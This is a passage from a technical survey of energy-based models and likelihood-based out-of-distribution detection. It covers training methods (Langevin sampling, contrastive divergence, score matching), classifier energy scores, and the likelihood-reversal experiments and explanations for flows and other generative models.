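p(a) / p(b) = exp(E(b) − E(a)).

An input with energy 3 is therefore about 7.4 times as dense as one with energy 5, whatever Z is.

Energies from different models can't be compared this way. Adding 5 to each energy in the earlier three-input example (0, 1 and 2) leaves the probabilities at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because it multiplies exp(−E) and Z by the same factor. Deciding which of two models makes a photograph more probable requires Z for both models, and calculating the probability of a region under one model requires that model's Z.

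Z also matters when an engineer merges two models, such as one of daytime photographs and one of night-time photographs. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives an example with two bell curves, one broad and one narrow, that should each have a weight of 0.5. Adding their values of exp(−E) gives the broad curve a weight of about 0.72, because its Z is larger.

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, suggest that for data such as video frames, researchers may have to give up normalised probabilities and work with energies alone. That would matter little for an OOD score, provided the energies rank inputs correctly.

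### The maximum-likelihood gradient

Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average negative log density of the data, which is

L = E_data[E(x)] + log Z.

Z depends on the network's weights θ, so its derivative matters too:

∇_θ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ −∇_θ E(x) exp(−E(x)) dx = −E_model[∇_θ E(x)].

The last step holds because exp(−E(x)) / Z is the model's own density. The full gradient is therefore

∇_θ L = E_data[∇_θ E(x)] − E_model[∇_θ E(x)].

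Gradient descent lowers the energy of training inputs and raises the energy of samples from the model. If the model gives the three inputs probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but half the training data are the first input and half are the second, the model produces the first input too often. Training therefore raises the first input's energy, in proportion to 0.67 − 0.50, lowers the second's and raises the third's. The changes stop when the model's probabilities match the data.

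Without samples from the model, training could lower the energy everywhere and learn nothing about density. The samples show where the model assigns more probability than the data support, and the energies of unfamiliar inputs are accurate only if training finds those regions.

### Langevin sampling

Nobody can draw exact samples from most energy-based models of images, so researchers approximate them. Langevin sampling starts from some image and repeatedly applies

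x ← x − η ∇ₓE(x) + √(2η) ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is fresh bell-shaped noise with variance 1. The slope term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise stops it from settling at the bottom. Z has no slope in x, so it drops out.

For the energy E(x) = x²/2, which describes a standard bell curve, the slope is x. With η = 0.1, a chain that starts at 10 moves on average to 9, then to 8.1, and reaches about 1.2 after 20 steps. If it keeps running, the variance of its positions settles at 1.05, close to the correct value of 1. A smaller step size reduces this error but slows the chain. With η = 0.01, the chain has only reached 8.2 on average after 20 steps.

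In practice, researchers often change the formula to save time. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used a step size equivalent to η = 1 but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, where the formula requires 1.41. In the bell-curve example, these settings would move every chain close to zero in one step, and the samples would have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1.

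Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler is no longer valid with reduced noise. They explain that the correct amount of noise overwhelms the slope of the energy once the steps are large enough to be useful. Training could in principle compensate by making the energy about 20,000 times flatter. That would preserve the ranking of inputs, but exp(−E) would no longer be proportional to the density.

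### Contrastive divergence and short chains

Contrastive divergence, an older shortcut, starts a chain at each training input and runs it for a few steps, often just one. Training then lowers the energy at the training inputs and raises it where the chains ended. A variant called persistent contrastive divergence stores the end points and continues from them in the next round, so the chains can travel farther during training.

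Short chains can leave the energy badly wrong far from the data. Suppose the data follow a bell curve around 0, and the network happens to have a second well in its energy at 50, as deep and wide as the one at 0. Half the model's probability then lies around 50, so half of all exact samples would come from there, and training on them would quickly raise the energy. But a 20-step chain that starts near 0 never gets close to 50, so the well stays, and an input of 50 gets the same energy as the most typical training input. Exact maximum likelihood can also leave errors in place, but much smaller ones, such as a narrow spike that holds a millionth of the probability.

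Chains that start from random noise can reach other regions. But Dai and Du point out that an energy function trained with short chains from noise may not give an accurate density, even if the function and its sampler together can generate valid images. Realistic samples are therefore weak evidence that the energies are accurate.

Grathwohl and colleagues used persistent chains, with 10,000 stored images and 20 steps per round, and restarted 5% of the chains from noise. Chains that started over each round needed at least 80 steps, and training still broke down eventually. Each step took about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier.

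With persistent chains, the researchers noticed that young chains almost always showed frogs and old ones almost always showed cars. If the chains had settled into the model's distribution, the images wouldn't depend on the chains' age. In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, Sustek (2023) traces much of the training instability to poor samples, which unbalance the two halves of the gradient, and proposes a training procedure that restores the balance.

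### Score matching

Score matching avoids sampling by fitting the gradient of the log density, called the score. For an energy-based model, the score is −∇ₓE(x), which doesn't involve the normalizing constant Z.

In one dimension, let s(x) = −E′(x) be the model's slope and s_d(x) the slope of the data's log density. The aim is to minimise the average of ½(s − s_d)² over the data. Expanding the square gives ½s² − s·s_d plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. The slope s_d is unknown, but multiplying it by the data density p_d gives p_d′, so integration by parts removes it:

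E_data[s·s_d] = ∫ s p_d′ dx = −∫ s′ p_d dx = −E_data[s′].

The objective becomes

E_data[½E′(x)² − E″(x)],

which needs only the model's energy and the training data. Suppose the energy is cx²/2 and the data have mean 0 and variance v. The objective is then ½c²v − c, which is lowest at c = 1/v. That is the correct energy for a bell curve with variance v.

For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, E″ becomes a sum of 3,072 second derivatives, and Dai and Du note that each one needs its own pass through the network. Diffusion models learn their slopes without these derivatives, by adding noise to the data and learning to remove it.

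Score matching measures the energy only at the data, so it would also miss the false well at 50. Dai and Du show that contrastive divergence becomes score matching when each chain takes a single, vanishingly small Langevin step from a training input.

Score matching also poorly estimates the relative sizes of separate clusters. If one cluster holds 90% of the data and a distant one holds 10%, the slopes inside each are almost the same as they would be with an even split. An energy function could therefore fit the slopes nearly perfectly and still make the two clusters equally dense. Training at many noise levels, as diffusion models do, reduces this problem.

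Most diffusion models output the slope of the log density directly instead of computing it from an energy. Dai and Du explain that such a network may produce slopes that don't match any energy function. Adding up the slopes along two paths between the same two images could give different values for the difference in log density. A network that outputs an energy avoids this problem, but training it takes more computation and memory.

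### Reading a classifier's logits as energies

A classifier with K classes computes K raw outputs f₁(x), …, f_K(x), called logits, before the softmax. Grathwohl and colleagues reinterpret each logit as the negative energy of an input together with a label:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Adding up the labels gives a density for the input alone, with energy

E(x) = −log(exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))).

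Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. Grathwohl and colleagues call the model of p(x, y) a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to ordinary classifiers that were not trained as density models. The resulting score takes almost no computation and uses information that the softmax discards. For example, suppose one input has logits (10, 0, 0) and another has logits (2, −8, −8). Each logit is 8 lower for the second input, so the softmax gives both inputs the same class probabilities of 0.99991, 0.00005 and 0.00005. Their energies, however, are about −10 and −2. If the energies described a density, the density at the first input would be e⁸, or about 3,000, times the density at the second.

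Liu and colleagues show a similar pattern with two real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Unfamiliar inputs should have higher energy than familiar ones, but the signs are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues plot −E(x), so high values on their graphs indicate familiar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro gives the correct formula but then describes unfamiliar inputs as usually having lower energy. Flagging low-energy inputs instead of high-energy ones would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. The training algorithm printed by Grathwohl and colleagues also has a sign error. If followed literally, it would raise the energy of the training data and lower that of the model's samples.

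### What the classification loss leaves undetermined

Liu and colleagues describe their score as provably aligned with the density of the inputs. The formula log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z does hold for the density that the logits define. But ordinary classifier training doesn't make that density match the data. For an input with correct label y, the classification loss is

−f_y(x) + log(exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))).

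Adding any amount g(x) to all the logits changes the two terms of the loss by −g(x) and +g(x), so the loss stays the same, but the energy becomes E(x) − g(x). Since g can be any function of the input, so can the energy. Choosing g(x) = 2E(x) turns every energy E(x) into −E(x). The classifier's predictions and loss are unchanged, but its energy now ranks inputs in the opposite order. Grathwohl and colleagues point out this freedom and train the density separately because of it.

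Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of ordinary inputs, and the argument has some merit. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. A small gradient step on the logits changes them in proportion to +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which lowers the energy in proportion to 0.16. Such a step lowers the energy of any input the classifier already labels correctly, unless all the class probabilities are equal. But it raises the energy only of the wrong labels for the same image. Maximum likelihood would also raise the energy of other images, and the classification loss has no term that does this.

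The changes of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 add up to zero, which suggests what the score measures in practice. Each class has a set of weights in the network's last layer, and plain gradient descent never changes the sum of these sets. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the sum towards zero. If it reaches zero, and the constants added to the logits also sum to zero, the logits average zero for every input and the energy simplifies to

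E(x) = (log p(1 | x) + … + log p(K | x)) / K.

The energy then contains no information beyond the class probabilities. The two inputs in the example would both have logits of about (6.7, −3.3, −3.3) and the same energy, −6.7. The energy could still detect OOD inputs better than the highest class probability, because it uses every class and keeps changing when the highest probability is already close to 1. But its success wouldn't show that the classifier had learned a density.

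Some classes may also have larger logits than others throughout the training data, so an image from one of these classes can look familiar even when the evidence for that particular image is weak. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on ordinary data before computing the energy. The correction is the same for every input, so it can't remove a shift that varies between inputs.

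### Training that fixes the energy

JEM training splits the log density of an image and its label into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

The usual classification loss trains p(y | x), and the maximum-likelihood gradient with Langevin samples trains p(x). Adding g(x) to the logits now changes log p(x), so the energy is no longer arbitrary, though the sampling still limits its accuracy. The architecture needs no change, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same logits to model both p(y | x) and p(x).

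On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues had trained JEM without batch normalisation, a standard component. Removing it from the standard classifier lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%, so the density training probably accounts for only a small part of JEM's loss in accuracy.

JEM's learned density varied by class. Among its generated images, the 100 with the highest density were all cars. Within each class, the highest-density images showed a centred object on a white background, and the lowest-density images had colourful backgrounds such as forests. A single threshold on this density could therefore flag some classes far more often than others, even though CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class.

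Liu and colleagues offer another way to fix the energy, which uses a collection of example outliers. They add a penalty when an ordinary image has energy above a margin m_in or an outlier has energy below a higher margin m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 and −5. (The main text of the paper swaps the ranges for the two margins, but its appendix has them in the right order.)

This penalty doesn't produce a density either. Let r be the probability that a training image at x is ordinary and not an outlier. The average penalty there is r(E − m_in)² + (1 − r)(m_out − E)² for energies between the margins, and it is lowest at

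E(x) = r·m_in + (1 − r)·m_out.

With the CIFAR-10 margins, an image that is certainly ordinary gets a score of −23, one that is certainly an outlier gets −5, and one equally likely to be either gets −14. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the full training objective has the same solution, so the score is equivalent to that of an ideal classifier separating ordinary data from the chosen outliers. That may be what a safety check needs if later outliers resemble the chosen ones, but the objective does not determine the score for an image unlike either collection.

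### Autoencoders and GANs as energy-based models

An autoencoder becomes an energy-based model if its reconstruction error serves as the energy. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) train such a model by maximum likelihood in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*. Because pixel values are bounded, the normalizing constant Z is finite for images, whereas the integral for the linear autoencoder is infinite. Training lowers the reconstruction error on real images and raises it on samples from the model.

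This trains the autoencoder to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, which its ordinary loss does not do. An unrecognisable shape that the network reconstructs almost perfectly now has high density, so a good sampler should find it and training should raise its reconstruction error. Short sampling chains that start from real images could easily miss such a shape, so Yoon and colleagues first search among the autoencoder's codes, then decode the results and continue with Langevin steps on the images.

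GANs are closely related to energy-based models because a generator can replace the Langevin chains. The energy network takes the discriminator's role, with low energy for real inputs and high energy for generated ones, and the generator learns to produce low-energy samples. If low energy were its only goal, its best strategy would be to produce the single input with the lowest energy over and over. Dai and Du show that adding a reward for the entropy of the samples, which measures how spread out they are, turns the contest into maximum likelihood:

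min over E, max over G: E_data[E(x)] − E_z[E(G(z))] + entropy of G(z).

For a fixed energy, the best generator now samples from exp(−E) / Z. If both networks are flexible enough and training succeeds, the energy equals −log p_data(x) plus a constant, whereas an ordinary discriminator would output 1/2 everywhere.

The entropy is hard to compute because it depends on the generator's density, which a GAN doesn't provide. A normalizing flow can serve as the generator because its density is exact, but the flow's restrictions also limit the samples. The learned energy can also become inaccurate if the generator doesn't keep up with its changes during training. Even so, a learned sampler can be more practical than Langevin chains. *No MCMC for me* (2020) uses one to train JEM and reports better classification and image generation than the original method.

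*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) trains an energy-based model and a denoising autoencoder together on handwritten digits. Each sampling cycle runs ten Langevin steps, adds noise, passes the image through the autoencoder and runs ten more steps. The energy network learns to distinguish the resulting images from real digits. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the generated samples and to produce outputs with low energy.

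The autoencoder can move a sample farther than a few Langevin steps would. It also accounted for most of the images' realism. On a version of the Fréchet distance adapted to digits, where lower is better, a conventional autoencoder scored 18,985 at best, the jointly trained autoencoder scored 3,463, and the full cycle scored 2,834.

The average energy also rose as more of a digit was covered, from 3.12 when a central square hid 20% of it to 11.00 when the square hid 50%. But a large energy gap didn't mean that the model had learned the distribution well. When Zemouri chose the stage of training with the largest gap between real digits and stored samples, the distance was between 8,790 and 20,593, and some models showed clear signs of mode collapse. Choosing the stage by the quality of the generated images gave distances between 2,834 and 4,589.

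## Image experiments in which unfamiliar data get higher likelihood

Normalizing flows and autoregressive models give Bishop's density check its fairest test because they compute their densities exactly. Nalisnick and colleagues ran that test on pairs of standard image collections and found that several models gave unfamiliar images higher density than their own training images, the opposite of what the check requires. Researchers usually call this density the input's likelihood, so the pattern is a likelihood reversal.

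### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN result

The best-known experiment trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles. It then evaluated the flow on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Images in both collections have 3,072 values. The unit of measurement is bits per dimension:

−log₂ p(x) / (number of values in x).

Lower numbers mean higher density. The unit comes from data compression, where a code built on the model would need about that many bits to store each value.

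| Glow's training data | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images | The same unfamiliar images under a Glow trained on that collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 1.262 |

The difference between 3.464 and 2.389 bits is per value, so over the 3,072 values in an image it adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the flow therefore assigns a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density it assigns a CIFAR-10 photograph.

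Nearly the whole spread of SVHN likelihoods lay above that of CIFAR-10, so a few odd images can't explain the reversal. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier wouldn't have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with other data. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CelebA images. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned much higher likelihood to house numbers, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, than to ImageNet images. The reversal also appeared in RealNVP, an older flow, in the autoregressive model PixelCNN, and in a variational autoencoder. The researchers left out GANs because GANs don't provide a reliable likelihood.

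Swapping the training and test datasets removed the reversal, and any explanation has to account for this asymmetry. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST lower likelihood than MNIST.

### The latent term and the volume term

A flow passes an input x through an invertible network f to get a latent vector z = f(x), which should follow a standard bell curve. Its log density has two parts:

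log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first is the density of the latent vector. The second, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches space around x. For example, if x is a single number and f doubles it, f spreads the inputs over twice the length, so the density of x is twice the density of z.

For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the latent term was slightly lower for SVHN's house numbers, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. Training favours flows that stretch space around the data, so the volume term was a likely cause. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with a version of Glow whose layers shift values but never rescale them by an amount that depends on the input, which makes the volume term the same for every image. SVHN still got higher likelihoods, so the flow must have been placing house numbers closer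 to the centre of the latent bell curve.

### Mean, variance and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues then approximated the constant-volume flow's log density by a quadratic curve around the average image. If two data sets have the same mean and their pixels vary independently, the difference in their average log densities is roughly

½ × Σ (curvature of log p) × (variance of unfamiliar data − variance of training data),

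where the sum runs over the pixel values. The curvature is negative because the log density bends downwards around its peak. Data with the same mean and a smaller variance therefore get higher likelihood. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Its average pixel variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel.

The formula accounts for the asymmetry and correctly predicts that a flow trained on ImageNet, the most varied collection, will assign higher likelihood to the others. Moving every pixel value towards 128, the middle of the brightness range, makes images greyer and reduces their variance. As the formula implies, this raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A completely grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than any photograph collection received.

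But the formula predicts the direction of the gap more convincingly than its size. If the model were an independent bell curve for each pixel value, with CIFAR-10's variances, SVHN's lower variances would raise its log-likelihood by about 385 bits per image relative to CIFAR-10. Glow's measured gap was more than eight times as large. The derivation also ignores how the shift applied to one part of an image depends on the rest, although the neural networks inside the flow are there mainly to predict that shift.

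### Image complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed that models give high likelihood to simple images. They estimated an image's complexity from its file size after lossless compression with formats such as PNG. The correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for Glow and PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

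The correlations pool twelve very different collections, so the results for individual collections are more informative. The table shows the AUROC for detecting each collection as unfamiliar, using either low likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 or large PNG file size alone.

| Unfamiliar collection | Low likelihood | Long PNG file |
|---|---|---|
| Images of one random colour | 0.024 | 0.000 |
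| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 |
| CelebA faces | 0.621 | 0.414 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On house numbers, the flow model Glow did almost exactly as badly as a check of PNG file size, which involves no training on CIFAR-10. Faces and traffic signs usually compress better than CIFAR-10 images, so complexity alone predicts that they get higher likelihood, but Glow gave them somewhat lower likelihood. Glow had evidently learned something about its training data that PNG file size doesn't measure.

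Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity directly. They averaged images of random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side, then enlarged the result to the original size. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. But averaging also pulls every value towards mid-grey, so this experiment can't separate the effects of simplicity and low variance.

In one of the paper's artificial collections, every image is a single random colour, and in another, every value in the image is random. Any particular pixel is equally likely to have any brightness in both collections, so its mean and variance are the same, and the quadratic formula predicts the same likelihood for both. However, Glow's likelihoods for the two were at opposite ends of the table. The collections differ in how well one pixel predicts the next.

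### Pixels that predict their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the layers of RealNVP to see what they had learned. Each layer, called a coupling layer, leaves some pixels alone and uses them to transform the others. A value x becomes

y = (x + t) × eˢ,

where a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the untouched pixels. The volume term is the sum of the scales, so training favours large values of s. But a large scale also enlarges y, which lowers the latent density unless x + t is close to zero. The layer does best when −t is an accurate prediction of x.

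If the typical prediction error is r, the best scale is 1/r, and the value then contributes −log r to the log density, plus a constant. Halving the error adds one bit to the log density. On this simplified account, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 would arise if the flow's prediction errors were about half as large on SVHN's house numbers as on CIFAR-10's images. Predicting a pixel in a plain wall or a painted digit from its neighbours takes little knowledge of house numbers.

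RealNVP normally divides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that layers trained on clothing could fill in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. They then changed the pattern so that each layer predicted the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The second and third layers still reproduced the missing half of a digit almost perfectly, even though the network had been trained only on clothing. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the values of the bottom half, which the second layer then used.

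These shortcuts raise the likelihood of almost any structured image. To weaken them, Kirichenko and colleagues used a pattern in which information had to pass through three layers before it could help predict the part it came from. Clothing then got higher average likelihood than digits. When the training data were faces, the average likelihoods of faces and house numbers moved closer together, but house numbers stayed slightly higher. Narrowing the networks inside the layers had similar effects. The shortcuts are clearly part of the cause, but weakening these two was not enough to rank faces above house numbers.

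The same kind of flow separated two collections of images when training raised the likelihood of one and lowered that of the other, so lack of capacity isn't the problem either. Ordinary training doesn't require this separation, because many densities fit the training images equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that some of these densities are arbitrarily high on any finite set of unfamiliar images. The architecture and training procedure therefore determine which density the flow learns.

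*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) gives strong evidence that the explanation extends beyond flows. It compares a full PixelCNN with a version that predicted each pixel using only pixels up to three rows above and three columns to either side. Samples from the restricted model had consistent textures but no recognisable objects. After training on CIFAR-10, the full model scored 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and the restricted one 3.25. Both scored 2.13 on SVHN. The full model's log-likelihood was therefore about 400 bits higher per CIFAR-10 photograph but no higher for SVHN's house numbers, so local detail was enough to produce the reversal.

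Diffusion models have a similar weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the parts of their lower bound on likelihood that come from low noise levels. The model restores fine detail at those levels, so this result fits the pixel explanation. Li and colleagues found that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, can also fail badly at OOD detection. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) still describes a bias towards simple inputs as inherent to likelihood-based methods.

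If modelling pixels directly causes the problem, modelling more abstract features should help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features computed by EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, house numbers had lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.73. With faces or house numbers as the training data, the AUROCs were close to 1. There are more than half as many features as pixel values, so the improvement can't come from lower dimension alone. But it relies on a second network that has already learned from a large labelled collection which differences between images matter. Järve and colleagues tested the same idea by fitting their density to a classifier's features.

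### The shape of the latent distribution

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the higher likelihoods to the single bell curve that most flows and variational autoencoders use as their latent distribution, or prior. Real data often fall into separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A smooth, invertible network can't split one bell curve into disconnected pieces, so some regions of high density remain between the clusters.

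A flow trained on two clusters in the plane gave points in the gap between them an average log density of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of ordinary points. With two separate bell curves as the prior, the average in the gap fell to −40.11.

In one image experiment, researchers trained models on two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and assigned each class to its own peak in the prior. This raised the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits from 1,648 to 2,822 for a variational autoencoder and from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow, so the digits' likelihoods no longer resembled those of familiar images.

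The distance between the peaks probably contributes more to this improvement than removing the mismatch in shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained models on one class at a time with a single bell curve, which should remove the mismatch, and digits still got much higher likelihood than under the two-peaked models. For Glow, the two peaks were at −50 and +50 in one latent coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. An image that lands halfway between them is 50 standard deviations from both and loses 50²/2 = 1,250 nats, which could account for most of the change.

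Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that this remedy is hard to apply to more complex data. Single CIFAR-10 classes were too diverse, so they had to use a cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The likelihood of house numbers fell, but the effect was limited for Glow.

### The entropy of the data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show how a reversal can arise even in a perfect model. For data from any distribution Q, the average log density under a model p_θ is

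E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − H(Q).

The KL divergence is a penalty for differing from the model. The entropy H(Q) depends only on how varied the data are. Unfamiliar data get higher average likelihood than ordinary data whenever their entropy is lower by more than their penalty is higher.

The earlier example of two bell curves around zero shows the same asymmetry as the image experiments. The ordinary data have standard deviation 1 and the unfamiliar data 0.1. Under a perfect model of the ordinary data, the penalty lowers the unfamiliar data's average log density by 1.81 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 2.30 nats, so it is 0.49 higher than that of the ordinary data. If the model is trained on the narrow distribution instead, the penalty for the wide one is much larger, and its average log density is about −49, compared with 0.88 for the training data.

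The scores in the first table allow a rough version of the same calculation for images. A Glow model's score on the kind of data it was trained on is an upper limit on that data's entropy, apart from sampling error. Treating these limits as estimates, house numbers have lower entropy than CIFAR-10 images by 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.41 bits per dimension. Their penalty under the CIFAR-10 model is 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.33. Subtracting this penalty from the entropy difference gives the observed gap of about 1.08.

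Entropy explains why a small penalty isn't enough to prevent a reversal, and the shortcuts that flows learn for predicting pixels are a plausible reason why the penalty is small. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that a perfect model should give zero density to images that could never occur in its training distribution, which would make the penalty infinite. Because the penalty is small, either the two distributions overlap or the fitted model is wrong about house numbers. Few people would expect a distribution of animals and vehicles to include house numbers, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may play a part.

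Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, but Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* by adding random noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. For Glows trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily from a very low value and approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01.

This small change has a large effect, which fits the entropy account, but noise would also lower the likelihood on the pixel account because it makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours. A deployed system couldn't use this method directly, because it would first have to identify the unfamiliar images to add noise to.

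### Low-dimensional structure

Models that assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on almost never generate house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability. Images occupy thin sheets within the space of all possible pixel values. An image's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can vary along its sheet. Simple images, such as house numbers, have a lower intrinsic dimension, so a model can concentrate very high density on them in a region so thin that it holds almost no probability.

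A hypothetical model with two sheets, one for complex images and one for simple images, shows how strong the effect can be. Complex images can vary in 20 directions and simple ones in 10. Both sheets extend a distance of 1 in each of those directions and are 0.01 thick in every other direction. The simple sheet has 10 more thin directions, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Even if simple images have only a millionth of the total probability, so that a million samples would contain about one, their density is still 10¹⁴ times as high as that of complex images.

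The geometric account also explains the asymmetry, since it requires the unfamiliar data to have the lower intrinsic dimension. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a related hypothesis, which distinguishes the densest region from the typical set, where nearly all the probability lies. The geometric account does not explain why a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives any probability to the region around images of house numbers. The reason may again be that the model has learned textures that both collections share.

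### Tables of data

Most of this evidence comes from images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, looked for reversals in all 47 tabular data sets of the anomaly detection benchmark ADBench. They trained NICE, a simple flow, on half of the normal records in each data set. They tested whether low likelihood distinguished the anomalies from the remaining normal records, and compared the results with those of 13 other detectors.

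The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best alternative. It scored below 0.5 on only one data set, yeast (0.465). Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the best scored only 0.63.

Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC may only mean that the data are hard to separate. They count a reversal only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and even the smallest winning margin exceeds a threshold. None of the 47 tabular data sets qualified at any of the thresholds they first chose, from 0.3 to 0.6. This test is strict, because a single detector that barely beat the flow would rule out a reversal. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the strictness. The largest margin by which any detector beat the flow on any of these data sets was 0.166, whereas the likelihood's AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN is typically more than 0.8 below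 that of good detectors.

Kim and colleagues explain this partly by dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small colour photograph has 3,072 values. If each column gives the unfamiliar data a similar entropy advantage, the total advantage grows in proportion to the number of columns. They prove a version of this for data whose columns, or blocks of columns, are independent.

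To test the effect of dimension on images, researchers reduced each image to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on these. When the model was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With CelebA as the training data, it rose from 0.12 to 0.47. All these values are below 0.5, so lower dimension weakened the reversal but didn't remove it.

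Kim and colleagues also argue that columns in a table predict one another less well than neighbouring pixels do. They measure this indirectly by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension of the data by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio was at most 2% for four image collections, compared with 39% to 81% for four of the tables. By one method, CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of 11 and SVHN of 7, which fits the geometric explanation because it requires SVHN to have the lower dimension. Tables with many strongly related columns, such as genetic measurements, may behave more like images, and Kim and colleagues treat these as exceptions to their account.

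### From dataset pairs to real shifts

A single clear case in which unfamiliar data get higher density refutes the general claim that a model's density will be low on such data, but it doesn't show how often a deployed system would meet such a case. Whether the reversal appears depends largely on which two datasets are paired and which one the model is trained on. In the component experiment with 1,024 components, training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN gave an AUROC of 0.23, while swapping the two datasets gave 0.99.

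The datasets in a pair also differ in many ways at once, including their objects, backgrounds, colours and sharpness, so no one can tell from the pair alone which difference changed the likelihood. Other pairs overlap in content. Serrà and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 shares some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar content shouldn't flag all of CIFAR-100.

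The experiments that alter one property at a time are a better guide to how a density threshold would work on a camera in the field. Greying an image raises its likelihood, and adding noise lowers it. Fog and dusk reduce contrast, and a badly focused lens removes fine detail, so the threshold might accept images more readily as conditions get worse. It could also reject images from a noisy sensor that are still easy to recognise. These predictions come from artificial changes, and only tests with real fog and lenses can confirm them.

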